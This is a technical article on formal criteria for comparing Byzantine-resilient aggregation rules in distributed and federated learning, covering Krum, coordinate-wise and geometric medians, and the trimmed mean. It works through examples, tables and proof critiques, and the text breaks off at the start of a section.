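# Formal robustness criteria for comparing Byzantine-resilient aggregation rules

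## Byzantine workers, aggregation rules and what a robustness criterion measures

Distributed machine learning trains one model on many machines at once. Each machine, called a worker, uses its own share of the data to compute a proposed change to the model, and a server combines the proposals into a single update. In federated learning the data never leave the workers, so hospitals, for example, can train a common model without exchanging patient records. The server usually averages the proposals, which works well when every worker follows the protocol but can fail completely when one does not. Since about 2017, researchers have proposed replacements for the average, called Byzantine-resilient aggregation rules, and several formal criteria that bound how far a rule's output can stray when some workers misbehave.

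### One round of training

A model is a list of $d$ numbers, its parameter vector, and $d$ can run into the billions. At the start of round $t$ the server broadcasts the current vector $x_t$ to all $n$ workers. An honest worker evaluates the model on its own data, or on a random sample of them, and computes the gradient of its loss, which is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. It sends this vector back. The server applies an aggregation rule $F$ to the $n$ vectors it has received and takes a step in the opposite direction:

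$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\, F(g_1,\dots,g_n),$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. With $F$ equal to the average, this is ordinary distributed gradient descent.

Up to $f$ of the workers are Byzantine. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982 for computer systems whose parts may behave arbitrarily. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to gradient descent. In that paper, a Byzantine worker may send any vector, knows the aggregation rule and the vectors of all the other workers, and can collude with other Byzantine workers. If it sends nothing, the server counts a zero vector. Most real faults, such as a stalled process or a badly drawn data sample, are less severe, but a guarantee that holds against this worker covers them too. The server is reliable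 and knows only that there are at most $f$ Byzantine workers, not which ones they are.

A single Byzantine worker can make the average equal any vector $U$ by sending $nU$ minus the sum of the other $n-1$ vectors. If sixteen workers send 1 and the seventeenth wants an average of −100, it sends −1716. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the same is true of every weighted sum in which all the weights are non-zero. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of hospitals that train together, describes the standard federated scheme, which weights each hospital in proportion to its patient records. One hospital can therefore control that sum as easily as an unweighted one.

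An obvious repair is to return the received vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule withstands one Byzantine worker but fails against two. One of them sends a vector so remote that it pulls the mean of all the vectors far from the honest ones, and the other sends exactly that mean. The server picks the second worker's vector because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances.

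### Five aggregation rules

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed instead, leaves the remote vectors out of the count. For each received vector $x_i$, let $N_i$ be the $n-f$ vectors nearest to it, $x_i$ itself included. Its score is

$$s(i)=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in N_i}\|x_i-x_j\|^2,$$

and Krum returns the vector with the lowest score. The intuition is that a Byzantine vector cannot fill its neighbourhood with accomplices. At most $f$ of its $n-f$ neighbours are Byzantine, so at least $n-2f$ are honest, and if it lies far from them its score is high.

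Krum has two versions, and checking code against a proof requires knowing which one each uses. The 2017 definition sums over the $n-f-2$ closest *other* vectors. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) explains the "−2". An honest worker is guaranteed only $n-f-1$ honest colleagues, and the rule drops one more so that some honest vector always lies at least as far away as every neighbour it keeps. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses what it calls a slight adaptation, the formula above, which discards the $f$ furthest vectors where the original discards $f+1$. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) also uses the adapted version but describes it as identical to the original, which does not match the 2017 text. The two versions can give different outputs. With five workers, one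 of them Byzantine, and inputs −10, 0, 1, 2 and 3.2, the original picks 1 and the adapted version picks 2. Some 2026 papers, such as *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, still define Krum with $n-f-2$ neighbours, but the sharpest known coefficients are for the version with $n-f$, so "Krum" means that version from here on.

Krum uses one gradient and discards the rest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that it can need up to $n$ times as many training steps as averaging when no worker is Byzantine, because a single gradient is much noisier than a mean of many. MultiKrum reduces this noise by averaging the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) notes that this is Krum when $m=1$ and the plain average when $m=n$, and sets $m=n-f-2$. The more common choice, used below, is $m=n-f$, the number of honest workers. "MultiKrum" can also mean an older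 procedure from the 2017 paper, which runs Krum, removes the selected vector and repeats. That paper requires $n-m>2f+2$, so with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the procedure can select at most six vectors.

The coordinate-wise median treats each of the $d$ coordinates separately and returns the middle of the $n$ values received. As long as Byzantine workers are in the minority, this value lies between two honest ones. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining $n-2f$, so any Byzantine value that survives also lies between two honest ones.

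The geometric median is the point $y$ that minimises the sum of distances $\sum_i\|y-x_i\|$ to the workers' vectors $x_i$. Because the distances are not squared, a distant vector pulls on the result no harder than a near one. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, but in higher dimensions it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) is (1,1,1), which lies off the plane through the three vectors. Their geometric median is their centre, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). There is no general formula for the geometric median, so servers approximate it by iteration.

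### Eight ones and nine zeros

Let $H$ be the set of $n-f$ honest workers. The honest average is the mean of their vectors, $\bar x_H=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}x_i$, and the honest spread is their mean squared distance from it, $\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|x_i-\bar x_H\|^2$. Ideally, the server would return the honest average, but it cannot compute it because $H$ is unknown.

The main comparison in Allouah and colleagues' experiments has 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. In an example with the same numbers of workers, each worker sends a single number, either 0 or 1. Eight honest workers send 1, while the other five honest workers and all four Byzantine workers send 0. Bareilles and colleagues use this kind of configuration to show how badly Krum can perform. The honest average is 8/13, about 0.615, and the honest spread is (8/13)(5/13) = 40/169, about 0.237.

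Krum scores each vector using its 13 nearest neighbours, including itself. For a zero, these are the nine zeros and four ones. The ones are each at squared distance 1, so the score is 4/13. For a one, the neighbours are the eight ones and five zeros, so the score is 5/13. Krum therefore returns 0. Both medians also return 0, the ninth of the 17 sorted values. The trimmed mean drops four zeros and four ones and averages the remaining five zeros and four ones to get 4/9. MultiKrum with $m=13$ averages the nine zeros and four of the ones to get 4/13.

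| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest average | Squared distance ÷ honest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0 | 0.615 | 1.60 |
| Coordinate-wise and geometric median | 0 | 0.615 | 1.60 |
| MultiKrum, m = 13 | 4/13 | 0.308 | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean | 4/9 | 0.171 | 0.12 |
| Plain average | 8/17 | 0.145 | 0.09 |

The plain average does best here. The four Byzantine workers sent the same value as five of the honest workers, so their vectors don't stand out, but they turn the honest majority of eight to five into a minority of eight to nine. A rule that follows the majority therefore outputs the value that most honest workers did not send. The average shifts by only $f/n$ times the distance between the mean of the Byzantine vectors and the honest average, so the shift here is $4/17 \times 8/13$.

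That formula also shows why the average fails, since the distance in it is unbounded. If one of the Byzantine workers sends −1700 instead of 0, the average drops to about −99.5, while every other rule in the table still returns a value between 0 and 1. An example with moderate inputs therefore cannot rank the rules. Ranking them requires a statement about all the inputs that the Byzantine workers might produce.

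### What a criterion has to fix

The natural target for a robustness criterion is the average of the honest workers' vectors, since the server would have used it if it had known which workers to trust. Most criteria bound the squared distance between this average and the rule's output. The oldest, (α,f)-Byzantine resilience, instead compares the expected output with the true gradient and mainly requires that the two point in broadly the same direction.

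A robustness criterion must also measure error relative to how much the honest vectors disagree. A fixed bound, such as staying within 0.1 of the honest average, is uninformative by itself because multiplying all the gradients by ten multiplies the error by ten. The choice of disagreement measure changes the resulting number. In the example, Krum's squared error is 1.6 times the honest spread but only 0.38 times the squared diameter, which is the largest squared distance between two honest vectors. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses the diameter, so its coefficients cannot be compared with those of a spread-based criterion without a conversion.

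Under either measure, when all honest workers send the same vector, the spread and the diameter are zero, so the rule must return that vector exactly. This rules out some plausible methods, including centred clipping, which starts from a guess, shortens every vector's deviation from the guess to at most a fixed radius τ, and adds the mean of the shortened deviations to the guess. No Byzantine worker can move the result by more than τ/n in one pass. Yet *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the honest workers all send 0, the Byzantine ones send τ/2, and the starting guess is 0. No deviation exceeds τ, so nothing is clipped, and with 4 Byzantine workers among 17 the output is 2τ/17, however many times the pass is repeated. The honest spread is zero, so no finite multiple of it covers the error. A rule that limits each worker's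 influence can therefore still fail if the limit does not depend on how closely the honest workers agree.

Finally, a guarantee can hold on average or for every input. The (δ,c)-robust aggregator treats the honest vectors as random and bounds the expected error. (f,κ)-robustness requires the bound to hold for all inputs and for every subset of $n-f$ workers that might be the honest one. The condition on subsets is stronger than it may look, because the server cannot tell which subset is honest. The same eight ones and nine zeros could have come from four Byzantine workers among the ones, in which case the honest average would be 4/13 and MultiKrum's output would be exactly right. The server must give the same answer in both cases, and any answer is at least 2/13 away from one of the two honest averages. Whether a rule satisfies (f,κ)-robustness depends on the rule alone, so one can check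 it mathematically before any training. A bound in expectation is weaker and can be enough for training, but it does little to limit the error in a single bad round.

### Why counting Byzantine workers is not enough

Statisticians have long had a simpler measure, the breakdown point. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines it for a finite sample as the smallest fraction of the inputs that one must replace to drive the output arbitrarily far away. It is $1/n$ for the mean and about 1/2 for the median. The paper also shows that about 1/2 is the maximum for rules whose output moves along when all inputs shift by the same amount, and the geometric median reaches it. Without that condition on the rule, the measure loses its meaning, because a rule that always returns 0 never breaks down. A published *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* assigns a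 breakdown point of one to a constant functional, which it calls "stupid".

The breakdown point also does little to distinguish reasonable rules from one another. Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean can all be set up to tolerate any $f$ below $n/2$, the most that any method can tolerate. When breakdown points do differ, the rule with the higher one can still have the larger error. With 17 workers, a trimmed mean that drops four values at each end breaks down when five are Byzantine, while the median breaks down only at nine. Yet in the example above, with four Byzantine workers, the median's error was more than three times that of the trimmed mean.

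Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, attribute the failures of earlier aggregation rules to the classical theory, which required a rule's output to stay bounded but set no standard for its quality. In one of their examples, no worker is Byzantine, and an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean of the distribution is 0, but Krum and the coordinate-wise median return +1 or −1, however many workers there are. The same problem appeared when they trained a digit classifier on 16 honest workers, with one image per worker per step and each digit half as common as the one before. The median-based rules stalled at 75% accuracy because they learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the data. To fix this, Karimireddy and colleagues propose describing every rule by two numbers, the fraction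 of Byzantine workers it tolerates and a constant for the quality of its output below that fraction.

The hard part of certifying an aggregation rule is establishing its constant. One first chooses a criterion, which determines what the constant means, and then proves a value for the given $n$ and $f$. One can rank rules by their proven values if each value is close to the best possible for its rule, rather than the result of a loose proof. If even the best value is too large, one can mix the workers' vectors before aggregating them and prove a new value for the combination. One then uses the constant to bound how well the trained model can do. The last step is to test the rules under attack, because a worst-case constant need not predict which rule holds up best against the attacks that people actually run.

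## Judging a rule by direction: (α,f)-Byzantine resilience

(α,f)-Byzantine resilience, the oldest criterion, comes from the same 2017 paper as Krum. Gradient descent can make progress without the exact gradient, as long as its steps point roughly downhill on average and are not too erratic. The criterion turns these two requirements into conditions on the aggregation rule.

### The definition

Suppose that each honest worker sends an independent draw of the same random vector $G$, whose mean $g$ is the true gradient. The Byzantine workers fill any $f$ of the $n$ positions with vectors of their choice, which may depend on all the others. Blanchard and colleagues call a rule with output $F$ (α,f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle $0\le\alpha<\pi/2$, if two conditions hold whichever positions the Byzantine workers occupy:

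1. $\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \ \ge\ (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \ >\ 0$.
2. For $r=2,3,4$, the moment $\mathbb{E}\|F\|^r$ is at most a linear combination of terms $\mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_1}\cdots\mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_{n-1}}$ with $r_1+\dots+r_{n-1}=r$.

The inner product in the first condition measures the expected output's component in the direction of the true gradient. With α = 30°, this component must be at least half as long as the gradient. The second condition limits the size of the output. For $r=2$, the bound is a multiple of $\mathbb{E}\|G\|^2$ plus a multiple of $(\mathbb{E}\|G\|)^2$, and it does not depend on the Byzantine vectors.

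The first condition does not limit the angle between the expected output and the gradient, even though α is written as an angle. If $g=(1,0)$ and $\mathbb{E}F=(1,10)$, the inner product is 1, so the condition holds even with α = 0, yet the two vectors are 84° apart. The usual proofs establish a stronger statement that does limit the angle: if $\mathbb{E}F$ lies within a distance $r<\|g\|$ of $g$, the angle is at most α, where $\sin\alpha=r/\|g\|$, and the first condition also holds. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) describes the first condition as keeping the angle small, which is true of the stronger statement but not of the definition.

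### What each condition contributes to convergence

Let $Q$ be the loss, and suppose that its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. One training step with learning rate $\gamma_t$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,Q(x_{t+1}) \le Q(x_t) - \gamma_t \langle \nabla Q(x_t), \mathbb{E}F_t\rangle + \tfrac{L}{2}\gamma_t^2\, \mathbb{E}\|F_t\|^2 .$$

The middle term is the progress, and the first condition makes it at least $\gamma_t(1-\sin\alpha)\|\nabla Q(x_t)\|^2$. The last term is the damage from overshooting, which the second condition bounds with $r=2$. Blanchard and colleagues choose learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, so the total damage is finite. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the total progress is finite too, so the gradient's norm cannot stay above any fixed positive level. A further argument shows that the gradient converges to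 zero.

Without the second condition, a rule could return $g+Z$ or $g-Z$ with equal probability, where the Byzantine workers can make $Z$ as large as they like. Its expected output would be exactly $g$, but a single step could move the model arbitrarily far.

The proof uses the third and fourth moments to show that the parameter vector stays in a bounded region. Blanchard and colleagues assume that, far from the origin, the gradient points within an angle β of the parameter vector, with α + β below 90°, so a step against the gradient leads back inwards. They track $(\|x_t\|^2-D)^2$ outside a ball of radius $\sqrt{D}$, and expanding it over one step produces powers of $\|F_t\|$ up to the fourth. This part of the proof uses the actual angle between $\mathbb{E}F$ and $g$, so it requires the rule to satisfy the stronger distance statement, although they say that their analysis uses only the definition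 of resilience.

### Krum's certificate, step by step

The 2017 certificate is for the original Krum, which scores each vector by its $n-f-2$ nearest others. Let $s$ be the total noise in one honest vector, so that $s^2=\mathbb{E}\|G-g\|^2$. (The paper writes $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ for $s$.) The certificate requires $n>2f+2$ and $\eta(n,f)\,s<\|g\|$, where the positive constant $\eta(n,f)$ is given by

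$$\eta^2 = 2(n-f)+\frac{2f\,\bigl[(f+1)(n-f-1)-1\bigr]}{n-2f-2} .$$

Krum is then (α,f)-Byzantine resilient with $\sin\alpha=\eta(n,f)\,s/\|g\|$.

The proof compares Krum's output with $M$, the mean of the honest vectors among its neighbours. At most $f$ of the $n-f-2$ neighbours are Byzantine, so at least $n-2f-2$ are honest, and the requirement $n>2f+2$ ensures that there is at least one.

Suppose first that Krum picks an honest vector. The mean squared distance between two honest vectors is $2s^2$, and a vector's nearest honest neighbours are, on average, no further from it than the other honest vectors as a whole. But Krum's choice depends on the vectors, so the one it picks need not be typical. The proof therefore sums the bounds for all $n-f$ honest workers, which gives $2(n-f)s^2$.

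If Krum picks a Byzantine vector, that vector's score is no higher than the score of any honest worker $i$. Worker $i$'s score may include distances to Byzantine neighbours, but these are bounded. Because Krum keeps only $n-f-2$ neighbours, some honest vector is at least as far from $i$ as every neighbour kept. This bound gives the fraction in $\eta^2$, where one factor of $f$ comes from the number of Byzantine vectors that Krum could have picked.

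With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, $\eta^2=26+472/7\approx 93.4$ and η ≈ 9.7, so the gradient must be nearly ten times as long as the noise. If it is twenty times as long, then sin α ≈ 0.48 and α ≈ 29°. The expected step then makes at least about 52% of the progress the true gradient would make.

The proof has a gap at the end, where it replaces the expectation of $M$ by $g$. This step treats the honest neighbours as a fair sample, although Krum selects them for being close. Suppose that 17 workers, none of them Byzantine, each send 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so that the true mean is 1. Krum nearly always picks a 0 and leaves out the furthest of the other 16 vectors, which is a 10 if any worker sent one. The neighbours' mean then averages only about 0.58.

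*Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) bounds the distance between $M$ and $g$ separately, and its result for Krum implies a constant of 14.6 instead of 9.7 for the 17 workers. A tighter correction is possible because $M$ averages at least $n-2f-2$ of the $n-f$ honest vectors, so its expected squared distance from $g$ is at most $\frac{n-f}{n-2f-2}s^2$, here $\frac{13}{7}s^2$. Adding the two distances, 9.7 and 1.4, gives about 11.0, which is safer than 9.7 for certifying Krum this way. The figures below use the published η.

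### Where the certificate stops applying

| Workers n | Byzantine workers f | η(n,f) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 17 | 4 | 9.7 |
| 17 | 7 | 31.8 |
| 101 | 5 | 16.0 |
| 170 | 40 | 71.2 |

The constant grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$ when $f$ is fixed and to $n$ when the Byzantine fraction is fixed. Adding workers therefore makes the condition for Krum's guarantee harder to satisfy, even though it makes a plain average of honest gradients more accurate. Some of this growth comes from the proof, which sums over all honest workers because any of them might be chosen. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller constant is possible.

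A more basic difficulty is that the gradient shrinks near a minimum but the noise usually does not. For the loss $x^2/2$, the gradient at $x$ is $x$, so with noise of standard deviation 1, the certificate for 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, applies only at distances above 9.7 from the minimum. Larger batches help, since averaging over $b$ data points divides the noise by $\sqrt b$. Each worker needs a batch of 94 if the noise from one data point is as large as the gradient, and about 9,300 once the gradient has shrunk to a tenth of that size.

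The convergence theorem assumes that the noise condition holds at every $x$ with the same α, so the noise must vanish wherever the gradient does. Blanchard and colleagues therefore read the theorem as a guarantee that training reaches a basin where $\|\nabla Q\|\le\eta s$. Inside the basin, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied a case in which each honest worker adds Gaussian noise to its gradient to protect individual records. The noise stays the same size while the gradient becomes arbitrarily small near a minimum, so no rule with a positive constant can satisfy the condition throughout training. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore require the condition only where the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold. With learning rates $1/\sqrt t$,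 they prove that the smallest expected squared gradient norm over $T$ steps is at most the larger of the squared threshold and a term of order $\ln T/\sqrt T$. This bound applies only to the best step, so it does not ensure that the model stays in the basin after reaching it.

In their experiments with 15 workers, the harder settings required batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that private training without Byzantine workers reached with batches of about 50. Some runs also reached reasonable accuracy despite violating even the relaxed condition. The condition is sufficient for resilience but not necessary, and real attacks may be weaker than the worst case.

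### Constants for other rules

Checking the definition directly is nearly impossible because the Byzantine vectors can be anything. Authors instead prove that a rule is resilient whenever $\eta_F^2 s^2<\|g\|^2$, for some constant $\eta_F$ that depends on the rule, $n$ and $f$. Guerraoui and colleagues call this the variance-to-norm condition and collect constants for several rules. They write the constant as $\kappa_F$, which is different from the $\kappa$ of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. $\kappa_F$ multiplies the noise's standard deviation to give a minimum length for the gradient, while $\kappa$ bounds the squared error by multiplying the honest spread, which is also a squared quantity.

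*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) gives the constants for the geometric median and for the mean around the median, which averages the $n-f$ values closest to the median in each coordinate. The entry for the trimmed mean is the square root of the bound that *Phocas* gives on its expected squared error. Minimum-diameter averaging averages the $n-f$ vectors whose largest pairwise distance is smallest. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a subset of vectors and then averages, in each coordinate, the selected values closest to their median.

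| Rule | Constant | n = 17, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum (original) | η(n,f) | 9.7 |
| Bulyan | η(n,f), with n ≥ 4f+3 | needs 19 workers |
| Geometric median | 2(n−f)√(n−f) / (n−2f) | 10.4 |
| Mean around the median | √(10(n−f)) | 11.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | √(n−f) | 3.6 |
| Trimmed mean | √(2(f+1)(n−f)) / (n−2f) | 1.3 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | √8·f / (n−f) | 0.87 |

This table is not a reliable way to rank the rules, because the proofs behind its constants differ greatly in how tight they are. The constant for the coordinate-wise median even falls as the number of Byzantine workers rises, from 4.1 with none among 17 workers to 3 with eight, because the proof sums over the honest workers and there are fewer of them.

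The constant for minimum-diameter averaging is too small to hold in general. Suppose 101 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, each send a single number. An honest worker sends $g$ plus a tiny jitter, except that with probability 1/96 it sends $g+9.8$ or $g-9.8$, so the total noise is about 1. With probability 0.63 there is at least one outlier. Fewer than 96 honest values then lie close to $g$, so the tightest set of 96 must contain a distant value. In that case all five Byzantine workers send a value slightly above $g-9.8$, and the tightest set includes all five. When there is no outlier, they send $g$. The expected output is about $g-0.32$. The published constant, 0.147, certifies the rule for every $g$ above 0.147, but at $g=0.2$ the expected output is about $-0.12$, so the expected step points uphill.

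Experiments also contradict the order in the table. For 20 workers, 6 of them Byzantine, the constant is 14.4 for Krum and 3.7 for the coordinate-wise median. In one test with these numbers in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, the Byzantine workers sent the negative sum of all the correct gradients, multiplied by $10^{20}$. Krum trained slowly but reached the same accuracy as training without an attack, while the median settled on a bad solution.

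### Corruption that differs by coordinate

The definition so far treats each worker as either entirely honest or entirely Byzantine, but faulty memory or a tampered network link can damage a few numbers in many workers' vectors. Xie and colleagues define dimensional (α,f)-Byzantine resilience for this case. In each coordinate, up to $f$ of the $n$ received values may be arbitrary, and the affected workers may differ from one coordinate to the next. The two conditions on the output stay the same. Ordinary Byzantine workers are the special case in which the same $f$ workers are affected in every coordinate.

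No rule that always returns one of its inputs can satisfy this definition, even with $f=1$. Suppose the model has at least as many coordinates as there are workers. The attacker replaces the first coordinate of the first worker's vector, the second coordinate of the second worker's vector, and so on, each with a very large value whose sign is opposite to that of the true gradient's entry. Each coordinate then has at most one bad value, but every vector contains one, so whichever vector the rule returns has a large negative inner product with the gradient. With 17 workers and a million parameters, changing 17 of the 17 million numbers is enough to make Krum fail.

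A similar attack defeats the geometric median, even though it does not have to return an input. Suppose all the honest vectors equal $g$ and the attacker subtracts the same large number $R$ from a different coordinate of each. By symmetry, the geometric median is then the mean of the damaged vectors. It is off by $R/n$ in each attacked coordinate, and this error grows without bound as $R$ increases.

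The coordinate-wise median, by contrast, keeps its constant $\sqrt{n-f}$ because the proof treats each coordinate separately. When Xie and colleagues flipped bits in one of the 20 workers' values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates, the coordinate-wise median and the mean around the median trained normally, while Krum got stuck at bad solutions for every value of $f$ they tried.

### Recent uses of the certificate

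Researchers still use this criterion to certify rules. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) call it the most widely used definition of robustness. They apply a rule separately to each layer of a neural network and prove that the combined rule remains resilient. For Krum, this also follows from the repaired bound on its squared error. Squared errors and noise variances both add up across layers, so the bound holds for the whole vector with the same constant. The method raised accuracy by up to 16% in their image classification experiments when they added cosine distance and clipping.

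*FORTA* (Shahul and Harshan, 2025) applies the criterion to a version of Krum that works on secret shares of the workers' updates. This version lowers the workers' scores towards a common minimum, but lowers them less for workers that an error-correcting decoder often flags, so those workers are less likely to be selected. The paper's definition of the criterion keeps the inner-product condition but omits the moment bounds, so the 2017 convergence theorem does not follow from it.

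The certificate is also easy to misapply to rules it does not cover. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues rely on it for the robustness of their protocol, but they use the version of MultiKrum that scores the vectors only once. Blanchard and colleagues only sketched a proof for the older version, which repeats the scoring, and listed the single-round version as an open problem. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first robustness proof for MultiKrum in 2026, under a different criterion.

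*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) uses the requirement on worker numbers as a yes-or-no test. Tolerating one Byzantine client requires five clients, and the study has only four, so it presents its run with two attackers as a stress test without a guarantee. Adding a fifth client would meet only one of the certificate's two conditions. With five clients, one of them Byzantine, η is 4.2, so the gradient would also have to be more than 4.2 times as long as the noise.

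### A direct link to descent, but only a yes or a no

The criterion's main strength is that its first condition fits directly into the inequality for one training step. It also tolerates errors that do little harm. A rule that always outputs $g/2$ makes an error half as long as the gradient, but it passes with α = 30° and only slows training. A criterion based on distance would rate it as badly as a rule whose equally large error changed the direction.

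Its main weakness is that it gives no graded measure of error. As the noise approaches the threshold, α approaches 90° and the guaranteed progress falls to zero. Past the threshold there is no guarantee, even against small biases that accumulate over many rounds. In *Phocas*, Xie and colleagues replace the angle with a bound Δ on the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}\|F-g\|^2$, which remains meaningful however small the gradient is. For the trimmed mean with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, Δ is $1.6s^2$. With a small enough fixed learning rate γ, the mean expected squared gradient norm over $T$ steps is at most Δ plus $2/(\gamma T)$ times the initial excess loss, so a smaller Δ gives a better guarantee. Guerraoui and colleagues later added a note to their paper calling (α,f)-Byzantine resilience "restrictive" and referring readers to an analysis with a more general definition. (f,κ)-robustness,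 for example, yields a weaker condition on the noise.

The criterion also assumes that all honest workers draw from the same distribution, which rarely holds in federated learning. In the earlier example of eight ones and nine zeros, suppose that each honest worker computes its gradient exactly, so the gradients differ only because the workers' data differ. The condition $\eta s<\|g\|$ then appears to hold, since $s=0$ and the honest average is 8/13. But Krum returns 0, so the inner product of its output with the honest average is 0 and training makes no progress.

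## Judging a rule by expected error: (δ,c)-robust aggregators

Krum and the medians can fail even when all workers draw from the same data and none of them is Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues based a second criterion on this finding. It bounds the expected squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, and the bound shrinks to zero as δ, the Byzantine fraction, approaches zero.

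### Failures without an attacker

In the coin-flip example from the first section, where honest workers send +1 or −1 at random, the true mean is 0, but Krum and the median are off by 1 no matter how many workers there are. The earlier certificates do not cover this case because they apply only when the gradient is large compared with the noise, and here the gradient is zero.

The coin-flip errors cancel over many steps because +1 and −1 are equally likely, but a skewed distribution produces an error in the same direction every time. Karimireddy and colleagues use the density $3\xi^{-4}$ for $\xi\ge 1$, which has mean 1.5, variance 0.75 and median $2^{1/3}\approx 1.26$. Suppose a model has a single parameter $x$ and its loss on a data point $\xi$ from this distribution is $(x-\xi)^2/2$. The gradient is $x-\xi$, so averaging takes the parameter to 1.5. The median of many workers' gradients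 takes it to 1.26, and adding workers or steps does not close the gap.

The paper lists Krum among the rules that fail on this density, but Krum's result depends on $f$, the number of Byzantine workers the server allows for. If the server sets $f=0$, Krum returns the value nearest to the average of all the values, which tends to 1.5 as workers are added. If the server allows for 4 Byzantine workers in every 17, Krum ignores the largest values and its output tends to about 1.21. A trimmed mean that drops the same fraction at each end tends to about 1.29. The bias in these two rules comes from guarding against attackers who are absent here, whereas no setting would remove the median's bias.

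The problem occurred in the neural network that stalled near 75% accuracy when trained to classify digits on an imbalanced version of the MNIST data set. In a typical step, about eight of the 16 single-image gradients came from the most common digit and four from the next. Gradients from the same digit lie close together, so Krum and the medians produced updates close to those of these two groups and ignored the rare digits as outliers. The test set was equally imbalanced, so a classifier that recognized only the two most common digits could still score about 75%. On a balanced test set, it would score about 20%.

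The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not stall. The trimmed mean's result is weak evidence, because the paper's default is to trim a fraction of values equal to the Byzantine fraction. That fraction was zero here, so the rule may have been the plain average.

Larger batches fix this failure if all workers sample from the same data, because averaging over many images makes the workers' gradients alike, but they do not help when the workers hold different data. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) sorted the images by digit before dividing them among honest workers. The most common digit was about 500 times as frequent as the rarest, and each worker used batches of 32. The plain average and centred clipping both reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise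 median. With shuffled data, every rule reached at least 97.7%.

### The definition

Suppose that the server receives $n$ random vectors, of which at least $(1-\delta)n$ come from honest workers. The honest vectors are independent, and $\mathbb{E}\|x_i-x_j\|^2\le\rho^2$ for every fixed pair of honest workers $i$ and $j$. A rule $F$ is a $(\delta_{\max},c)$-robust aggregator if, for every $\delta\le\delta_{\max}$,

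$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_H\|^2\le c\,\delta\,\rho^2 .$$

The expectation is over the vectors and any randomness in the rule. $\delta_{\max}$, at most 1/2, is the largest Byzantine fraction the rule tolerates, and $c$ measures the quality of its output below that limit. Later papers shorten the name to (δ,c)-robust aggregator. If the honest vectors all have the same mean and the same total noise $s$, then $\rho^2=2s^2$.

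The bound is zero when ρ = 0 or δ = 0. When ρ = 0, the honest vectors are all equal and the rule must return their common value. When δ = 0, there are no Byzantine workers and the rule must return the plain average exactly, however noisy the vectors are. (α,f)-Byzantine resilience has no requirement like the second.

Krum and the medians cannot satisfy the definition with a constant $c$. On coin flips $\rho^2=2$, and with many workers the squared error of these rules stays near 1 however few workers are Byzantine. So $c$ must be at least about $1/(2\delta)$, which grows without limit as δ approaches 0. The next table gives the figures when any Byzantine workers send the less common of the honest workers' two values.

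| Workers | Byzantine workers | Expected squared error ÷ ρ² | Smallest c that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4 | 0.52 | 2.2 |
| 17 | 1 | 0.33 | 5.7 |
| 17 | 0 | 0.33 | none |
| 1001 | 1 | 0.48 | 476 |

Krum and the medians fail the definition because no single value of $c$ works for them at every $\delta$. For a fixed $n$ and $f$ with $f\ge 1$, however, any rule whose expected squared error is at most $K\rho^2$ meets the bound with $c = K/\delta$, which is $4.25K$ for 17 workers with 4 Byzantine. A comparison of two rules in a single deployment should therefore use the product $c\delta$.

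The criterion also treats an error that cancels over many steps the same as a lasting bias. For the median with many workers and no attacker, the squared error is about half of ρ² on coin flips and only 4% of ρ² on the skewed density, but only the skewed density leads training to the wrong answer. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that Krum and the medians may suffice for standard image tasks with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian and hence symmetric.

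### Why the error cannot shrink faster than δ

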